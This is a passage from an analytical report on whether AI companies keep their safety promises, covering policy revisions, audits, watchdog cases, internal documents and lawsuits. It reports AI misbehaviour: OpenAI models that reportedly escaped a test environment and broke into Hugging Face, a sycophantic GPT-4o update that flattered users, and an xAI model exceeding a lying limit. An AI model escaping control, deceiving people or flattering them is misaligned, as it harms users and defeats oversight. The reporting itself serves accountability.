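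Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the pause commitment, but it had already begun treating the RSP as outside its legal obligations. On that view, California could not have fined the company for breaking the commitment or required it to justify the change. A court might disagree, because the law defines a framework broadly as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, which also describes the RSP.

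A company that faces penalties for missing its targets has an incentive to set easy ones, so it is reasonable to have a separate voluntary policy that lets it aim higher than the law requires. But Anthropic's best-known promises were in its voluntary policy, the RSP. The new law did not make the RSP binding, and Anthropic could change it with less legal risk than the document the law covered.

Revisions to Anthropic's voluntary RSP and its legally binding compliance framework are closely linked. On 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the RSP appeared, the company revised the risk levels in all four categories of the compliance framework. The framework's changelog gives "evolving threat models and capability assessments" as the reason but doesn't specify whether the levels became stricter or looser. In July the company revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to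 match version 3.4 of the RSP, published 16 days earlier.

Outsiders can't fully check these revisions. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, and only the July version was on the portal that hosts it. Readers could see the company's one-sentence descriptions of the changes but could not compare them with the original wording or check whether the first version had included a form of the pause commitment.

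The missing texts also affect how to classify some changes to the RSP. Version 2.2 included plans for independent checks of Anthropic's security, with sample audits and attacks staged by well-known experts, but version 3.0 did not. The July compliance framework contains a shorter statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu counts this as a silent relocation, and the total for weakened commitments includes it. But if the shorter promise was already in the compliance framework in February, Anthropic replaced a detailed voluntary plan with a vaguer duty that California can enforce, which is not clearly a loss.

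Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic's compliance framework goes further towards this than California requires, by promising a changelog as well as a justification. A redline would supply the list automatically, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter. For two of the five changes in version 3.1 of the RSP, Anthropic's redline and summaries together didn't make clear whether the promise had become stronger or weaker. The AI Office is better placed than most readers to find out, because it receives every signatory's full updates and could calculate each company's silent revision rate itself.

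## Audits of whether companies kept their promises

A company can break a safety promise without announcing it or changing its written policy. This in effect reverses a decision, but comparing versions of the policy won't reveal it. Several outside groups have done audits that can find such reversals by comparing what AI companies promised with what they did, or at least with what they published about it.

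### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

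Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator (480 pairs in all), using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

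The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 23 percent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points in the text but full marks in the table.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. The researchers defend this rule by arguing that the promises were public and that a company can raise its score by publishing more. But the rule makes scores depend on both keeping promises and documenting them. For example, companies would average 53 percent if they kept 80 percent of their promises and documented two-thirds of those, or if they kept only 53 percent and documented all of them.

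The problem is worst for model weights, because a company has good reason not to describe its defenses to thieves. Wang and colleagues agree, but note that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. Even so, a zero on this commitment is very weak evidence that a company neglects security.

Some of the scoring rules were generous. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but still received full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the overall average would fall from 53 to 50 percent. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct undermined it. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores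 may therefore overstate how many promises companies kept.

The detailed results show more about priorities than the averages do. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, so a company would do that even if it had promised nothing. Safety results, however, can embarrass a company or give its critics material.

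The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the promises better. To measure the effect of signing, they would have needed to compare the signers with similar companies that did not sign.

### Late and missing documents

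The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each company had promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that most of the sixteen signers, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. In its tracker, the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific severe risks, such as biological weapons and deceptive models. xAI had published a draft consisting largely of placeholders and did not complete it until August.

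Several companies also released models that year without the usual safety documents. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report for it, and that OpenAI planned no separate report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. In July, xAI launched its flagship model with no report, as Nolan (2025) described in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. These releases came before January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

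Failures to publish safety reports are still relevant to priorities, because publishing a report is much easier than pausing development, so a failure to do it is harder to excuse. But a report doesn't make a model safer by itself, and a company could test its models carefully without publishing one. Waiting a week for a report can also be expensive if a rival is about to launch.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its safeguards

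The Midas Project now records alleged violations of safety policies on a website called Watchtower. One of its main cases concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI states that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold.

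OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. Gallagher notes that OpenAI announces the safeguards in the introduction to its safety report but concedes on a later page that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the accusation. The company argued that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy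 group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public tests of long autonomous tasks.

OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule in the report that accompanied the model, when waiting for better safeguards would have delayed a product meant to regain the company's lead in coding. That timing fits the prediction that companies weaken promises when keeping them starts to cost them money. But OpenAI created the problem itself by rating the model High as a precaution, and a company determined to avoid its own rules could have rated it lower. The episode modestly favors the view that revenue came first, but drafts from when OpenAI wrote the rule would do much more to settle the question than further argument about its wording.

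OpenAI's defense became harder to use in July, when two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models worked independently for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of autonomy. Several experts thought the models had also reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, at which the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

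OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had reached that level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised to publish a technical report after a review. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical level on a plain reading of the framework, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. To meet the definition, a model must find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind.

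The California Attorney General opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. He sued the company in November, as he announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. No court has tested these allegations yet. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead of its AI safety law, so the court might rule against OpenAI without deciding what the company's framework required.

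In September, the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check whether a document exists much more easily than they can settle what an ambiguous sentence meant.

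### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but it published none with the launch.

When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, Google added that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for the new model, which seems to conflict with Google's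 first answer.

Google may nevertheless have kept its promise, since a company can evaluate a model without publishing the results. The underlying model had also changed less than the difference between the two scores suggests, because Deep Think gets more time to reason. But the only evidence outsiders had of the extra evaluations was Google's own statement, which it made only when pressed. Publishing the model card a week earlier probably wouldn't have hurt Google much, so the lapse looks more like haste or poor coordination than a decision to trade safety for a large commercial gain.

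### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test left much less room for interpretation, and its new coding model clearly exceeded that limit. xAI did more than argue that the limit was unsuited to a coding model. In the model's safety report, quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, xAI also argued that the model was less capable of dangerous tasks than Grok 4 and would see little use as a general assistant.

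These are reasons to write a different rule for coding models, but xAI had published its rule only a week before. It must have known, or could easily have found out, that the model it was about to release exceeded the limit. Either the people who wrote the framework did not consult those preparing the release, or xAI didn't expect to follow the limit. Both suggest that the framework had little influence on releases. xAI also faced no legal penalty at the time. When Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, California's governor had only just signed the law that would make companies follow their frameworks.

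xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just within the limit. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but it appears to be the share of lies. The limit may have worked as intended, by making xAI train the model to lie less. xAI could also have trained the model to do well on this particular test. A one-point margin is too small to matter in any case. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three points in either direction.

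xAI broke a promise that was easy to check, but keeping it would have given the public little protection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* explains that a model can avoid lying on MASK by refusing to answer or being evasive, so staying below the limit would not have shown that a model was honest. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63 percent of the time and was honest only 14 percent of the time. MASK also tests whether a model will lie under pressure, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own.

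### The AI Safety Index

Watchdogs look for violations, so they rarely report the promises that companies kept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than violations. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A.

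Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. No company received better than a D+ for its plans to control AI that might exceed human abilities.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near a danger threshold. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Since all four of the highest-ranked companies did this, these reversals are poor evidence for ranking them by their priorities. They suggest that the companies faced a common pressure, most likely competition, and that none valued the promise enough to resist.

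Anthropic's score hardly changed after it dropped its pause commitment. Its overall score was 2.64 in July 2025, 2.67 in December and 2.66 in July 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks rose over the same period, from C to C+ to B-. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for dropping the commitment but praised the new policy's detailed thresholds and external reviews. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing a better document even as it withdraws its most important promise. The index measures the overall quality of a company's safety practices, so its grades aren't a record of whether the company kept its promises.

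Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute had meanwhile added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, but xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire. This left the reviewers with less evidence, and answering is one of the indicators.

The institute campaigns for strong limits on advanced AI and designed the index to pressure companies through their reputations, so it isn't a neutral auditor. One indicator measures whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that declines because it thinks such a ban would be harmful loses credit. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the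 index penalizes companies that release their models openly. It argued that customers can build in their own safety controls and that outside scrutiny is itself a protection.

The reviewers gave the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but several of them share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. When these groups agree about a company, their judgments are therefore not entirely independent.

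The July edition was still the latest on the institute's website on 2 December. Its grades therefore do not reflect the Hugging Face attack, the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators, or Anthropic's training delay.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Seoul promise and later cases | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
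| OpenAI | 83% | Disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Hugging Face attack and missing risk assessments | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | No clear breach; dropped its pause commitment | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | Dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | None of the cases above | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | None of the cases above | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Missed part of the Seoul promise | D+ (1.32) |
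| xAI | Did not sign | Late framework; exceeded its own honesty limit | F (0.65) |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework published | F (0.33) |

OpenAI came first in the White House study but has since faced more accusations of breaking its promises than any other company in the table. Both results can be right, because Wang and colleagues gave points for published evidence up to 2024 and did not subtract any for conduct that contradicted it. The Midas Project looks for contradictions, and OpenAI's long safety reports give it a lot to examine. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a concession in one of those reports.

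OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator in the White House study, 25 to 24, and the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments. The ranking also depends on how the researchers add up the points. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

How Anthropic fares in an audit depends on whether dropping a promise counts as breaking it. Anthropic removed its pause commitment before any model triggered it, so an auditor who checks only whether companies obey their current policies would find no violation. Gallagher still treats the removal as the most important of the Midas Project's cases, because existing laws do nothing to prevent it. An audit limited to current policies favors a company that withdraws a promise in advance over one that keeps the promise on its website but interprets it loosely.

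Counting violations would make xAI look worse than Mistral, because xAI published a numerical limit and broke it, while Mistral did not publish the framework it had promised in Seoul and so had no such limit to break. A fair comparison would require knowing how many times each company's promises applied, including the times it kept them. None of these audits provides that total.

xAI has a poor record in each source that covers it, and Anthropic is at or near the top in both sets of scores. This is some evidence that the two companies weigh safety differently, though much of the gap may come from how well they document their work. The audits agree less about how the leading companies compare, and the evidence doesn't support a firm ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

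### What happened in the chemical industry

Older voluntary programs allow a comparison that the AI audits lack, between companies that made a promise and similar companies that didn't. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry adopted after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's trade association required its members to accept a code on health, safety and the environment, but at first there were no independent inspections or serious penalties for ignoring it.

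Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the effect of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. US law requires factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. King and Lenox used these reports for more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted the releases by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that stayed out.

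*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), accounted more carefully for differences between companies that joined Responsible Care and those that did not. It estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 percent, compared with similar plants owned by non-members. But a separate study by the same researchers found that the program reduced accidents by about 69 percent.

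The difference may arise because accidents hurt the company as well as its neighbors. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and attracts press coverage, whereas a company bears little of the harm from routine pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they should be better at keeping promises that also protect their own business, such as securing model weights against theft, than promises that mainly protect the public.

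Evidence from other industries suggests that outside checks matter. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and de Leon, 2004) found that western US ski resorts in a voluntary program without independent oversight had worse environmental ratings than resorts outside it. By contrast, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits, reduced their pollution more than comparable uncertified plants.

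These studies are too few to give a precise base rate, but they suggest that, as a starting point, observers shouldn't assume companies that make a voluntary promise will behave better than those that don't, unless someone checks whether the promise is kept. In the terms used for reversals, signing an unchecked promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The White House scores don't contradict this, even though early signers did better than later ones, because every company in that study had signed and the scores measured published evidence instead of actual harm.

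The analogy with chemicals has serious limits. King and Lenox could measure pollution at every plant, using data that companies were legally required to report. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI company's conduct is. Also, only a handful of companies lead AI development, and most of them signed the same commitments, so there are almost no non-signatories to compare them with.

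Pollution also happens every day, while the worst AI risks involve rare events. Suppose a careless company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance. After three years, the careless company still has a 97 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99.7 percent for the careful one. A clean record would therefore hardly help to distinguish them, even though one is ten times as dangerous. Auditors of AI companies have to examine precautions and near misses, such as the Hugging Face attack, because they can't wait for enough disasters to compare.

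AI companies may soon face more outside checks than the chemical industry did in the program's early years. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors can see every release decision, including canceled or delayed launches, they could count the promises a company kept as well as those it broke.

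## Internal documents, testimony and staff accounts

Companies make most of their launch decisions where no auditor or journalist can see them. But reporters, courts and former staff have made parts of the internal record at OpenAI and Meta public. Readers can use these records to check some conclusions that outsiders had drawn from public conduct alone.

### What OpenAI's testers said about GPT-4o

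OpenAI said in its account of the April 2025 update that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy before the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, described a more specific warning.

OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI launched HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had tried it after these tests and found it too eager to prolong conversations and flatter the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss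 the sycophancy before the launch.

Both accounts may be literally true, because a Slack discussion may not count as an explicit flag in a formal review. But someone who read only OpenAI's version would think the warning was much vaguer than these employees describe.

The Times also reported that the share of users who returned each day or week had impressed OpenAI. By April 2025, this had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks it because people return to a useful product. They may also return to one that flatters them, and the return rate alone doesn't show which reason applies.

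The evidence for the motive is weaker than retellings suggest. According to The Decoder, management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". The Times reported only that performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions, and it quoted nobody saying the aim was to raise engagement. Managers may have believed that users' preferences were the better guide to quality.

Even so, the launch looks worse given that OpenAI's own specialists had already named the problem. Under the earlier illustrative figures, an observer who started at even odds would be 38 percent confident that OpenAI was safety-led after considering the launch alone. If a safety-led company whose specialists had named the problem would launch only 30 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent, that confidence falls to 27 percent.

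The rollback was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman had hinted at this in public when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep. Users also benefit from those gains, so this choice doesn't prove that revenue came first. But OpenAI could have gone back further and chose not to. Few people could have learned this from an announcement of "more balanced responses".

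In August, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, and outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health. Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

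Altman announced the plan for erotica in the same month. The memo, as reported, doesn't mention that plan, but it shows that managers were worried about user numbers when they relaxed the rules. The plan also reversed a 2021 ban on developers using OpenAI's models for adult content. OpenAI had imposed the ban after an internal dispute over Replika, a companion app whose users had become emotionally dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and had opposed Replika's access, said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

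### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out for staff and contractors how the company's chatbots could behave. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

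Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". It had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the new version. Without the leak, outsiders would not have known that the rules had allowed such conversations or that Meta had changed them.

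Messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit, and made public in January 2026, make it less likely that a few bad examples slipped into a document of that length by mistake. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the messages. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Meta's head of global safety agreed. In March two employees wrote that staff were working on romantic chatbots that minors would be allowed to use. They also wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls, although staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off.

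The filing also contains evidence in Meta's favor. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that posed as minors. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" so that adults could have racier conversations. The state cited no documents from Zuckerberg himself, only other people's accounts of his views. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

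The messages show that safety staff objected and, according to colleagues, lost the argument over parental controls. The reason they lost is less clear. None of the messages Reuters quoted mentions revenue, and the meeting summary cites "general principles of choice and non-censorship", which are much like OpenAI's principle of treating adults like adults. Critics who inferred that Meta had knowingly accepted a risk to teenagers were probably right, but the claim that it did so for money is still an inference.

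Another document from the same lawsuit shows how easily readers can misinterpret such evidence. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67 percent of the time. New York University's engineering school lists the story as *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios, the original outlet, now uses the headline *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), which specifies that Meta had not released the product. If Meta held it back because of the results, the tests are evidence of caution.

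In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully violated New Mexico's consumer protection laws and ordered it to pay $375 million (Newsday, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The state's case relied on investigators who posed as children on social media, according to CBS News (2026), so the verdict doesn't establish why Meta built its chatbots as it did.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

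In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise seemed to show a serious commitment, because the team's chips would not be available for products. Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team, whose two leaders had just left.

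*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

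The promise was hard to check even from inside the company. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. At an even 5 percent a year, it should have received about 4 percent by the time OpenAI dissolved it, ten months after the announcement. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker later found the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That would be a quarter to a half of what it was due even at 5 percent a year.

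The comparison depends on what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of all the computing power OpenAI had by 2024, and that total had doubled since July 2023, the team received 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 amount and was not necessarily far behind an even schedule. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but it could no longer make that argument for this team once it had dissolved it.

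The refused requests are better evidence of priorities than the disputed percentage, because chips were scarce and a promise to reserve them matters most when other teams want them. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and soon rehired him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire Altman and lost influence afterward. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI may never have been willing to deliver what it promised. If the shortage came later, the company's priorities may have shifted because Sutskever lost power.

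OpenAI made no public decision to reduce the team's share, so outsiders could not see a reversal until former staff spoke. Anyone who treated the announcement as strong evidence of OpenAI's commitment overestimated that commitment.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial in spring 2026 produced sworn evidence about several launches.

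According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

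If Murati is right, Altman gave her a false reason to skip a safety check. That alone doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review. Musk's lawyer alleged that it did, and asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, about it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer would prove the facts. His answer is therefore not evidence that the release happened as alleged.

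Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, described another case. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it. She says in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* that the model posed no great risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents. Failing to follow a review process when little is at stake is weak evidence of how a company would behave in a crisis, but it does show that the process didn't reliably control releases, even those by OpenAI's closest partner.

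Former board members also testified that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling the board. One of them, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board was supposed to oversee the commercial business, but without notice it could not have stopped the launch.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had put profit before safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury took two hours to conclude that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the time limit. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't refute the testimony, which remains one side's evidence that no one ruled on. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide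 meeting* that several other witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Some lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for deaths or mental illness also allege that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team because of competition, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. It quotes an employee as saying that staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

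This is still an allegation, but if a court confirmed it, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI had put a launch date ahead of safety. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same claim in nearly the same words, but the two documents come from the same lawyers and count as one source. The Lines complaint also repeats Murati's criticisms of Altman, so adding the lawsuits to the trial evidence may count her criticisms twice.

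Both complaints present their evidence in a misleading order. They quote a warning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", then say that OpenAI "instead" rushed GPT-4o to market. Kahn's report shows that Leike published that warning on the Friday he resigned, and OpenAI had presented GPT-4o earlier that week. Altman therefore couldn't have taken the published warning into account when he approved the launch, although Leike's team may have said similar things in private before then.

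These cases may also end without settling the question of motive. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, brought by the parents of a teenager who killed himself, includes a claim of strict liability for defective design. A court can hold a company liable on that claim without deciding why it launched the product when it did. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, which may be most useful to outsiders for the internal records they bring to light.

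### Who selects the evidence

Lawyers choose the documents that help their clients, and any large company produces enough messages to include some damaging ones, whatever its priorities. Suppose that staff at a careful company write one damaging message in every 100,000 and staff at a careless company write one in every 10,000. If each company has two million messages, the careful one has 20 damaging messages and the careless one has 200. A filing that quotes the ten worst could be about either company. Records of what managers did after a warning are better evidence of a company's priorities than the warning itself, because staff at careful companies also raise objections.

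Witnesses have interests too. Murati has co-founded her own AI company since leaving OpenAI, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, holds a stake in it worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Testimony against a witness's own interest deserves more weight. Campbell, for example, conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's company xAI. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related" in testimony quoted by techyes (2026), and said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. By Kahn's account, she was also involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips, so it is too simple to cast her as defending safety against Altman.

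Departing staff may exaggerate because they lost an internal argument, but OpenAI also gave them a reason to keep quiet. Its exit agreements let it take back vested shares from former staff who criticized it. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, the public probably heard fewer complaints than staff had. Those who spoke to Kahn mostly described one team of about 25 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent reports would be.

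Companies also control what enters the record. Tech Brew notes that an independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's firing produced no written report, so no court can order OpenAI to hand one over. OpenAI let some employees speak to the Times, but it presumably did not choose the most critical ones.

### How often the outside reading was right

| Decision | What outsiders could reasonably infer | What the inside evidence adds | Basis | Result |
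|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Managers trusted good test results over vague doubts | Staff had discussed sycophancy by name; users returned more often | Staff interviews, partly confirmed by OpenAI | Right, but too mild |
| OpenAI rolls the update back | The rollback ended the problem | The restored version was also sycophantic | Times report and Altman's post | Too generous |
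| Meta allows romantic chats with minors | Meta knowingly accepted the risk | Safety staff objected; Zuckerberg reportedly rejected parental controls | Messages selected by the state | Probably right; motive unclear |
| OpenAI promises 20 percent of its computing power | The promise was a costly commitment | The team got far less and leaders refused its requests | Mostly anonymous staff | Too generous |
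| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, May 2024 | Competition may have hurried the launch | Testing allegedly shrank to a week | Allegations in lawsuits | Untested |

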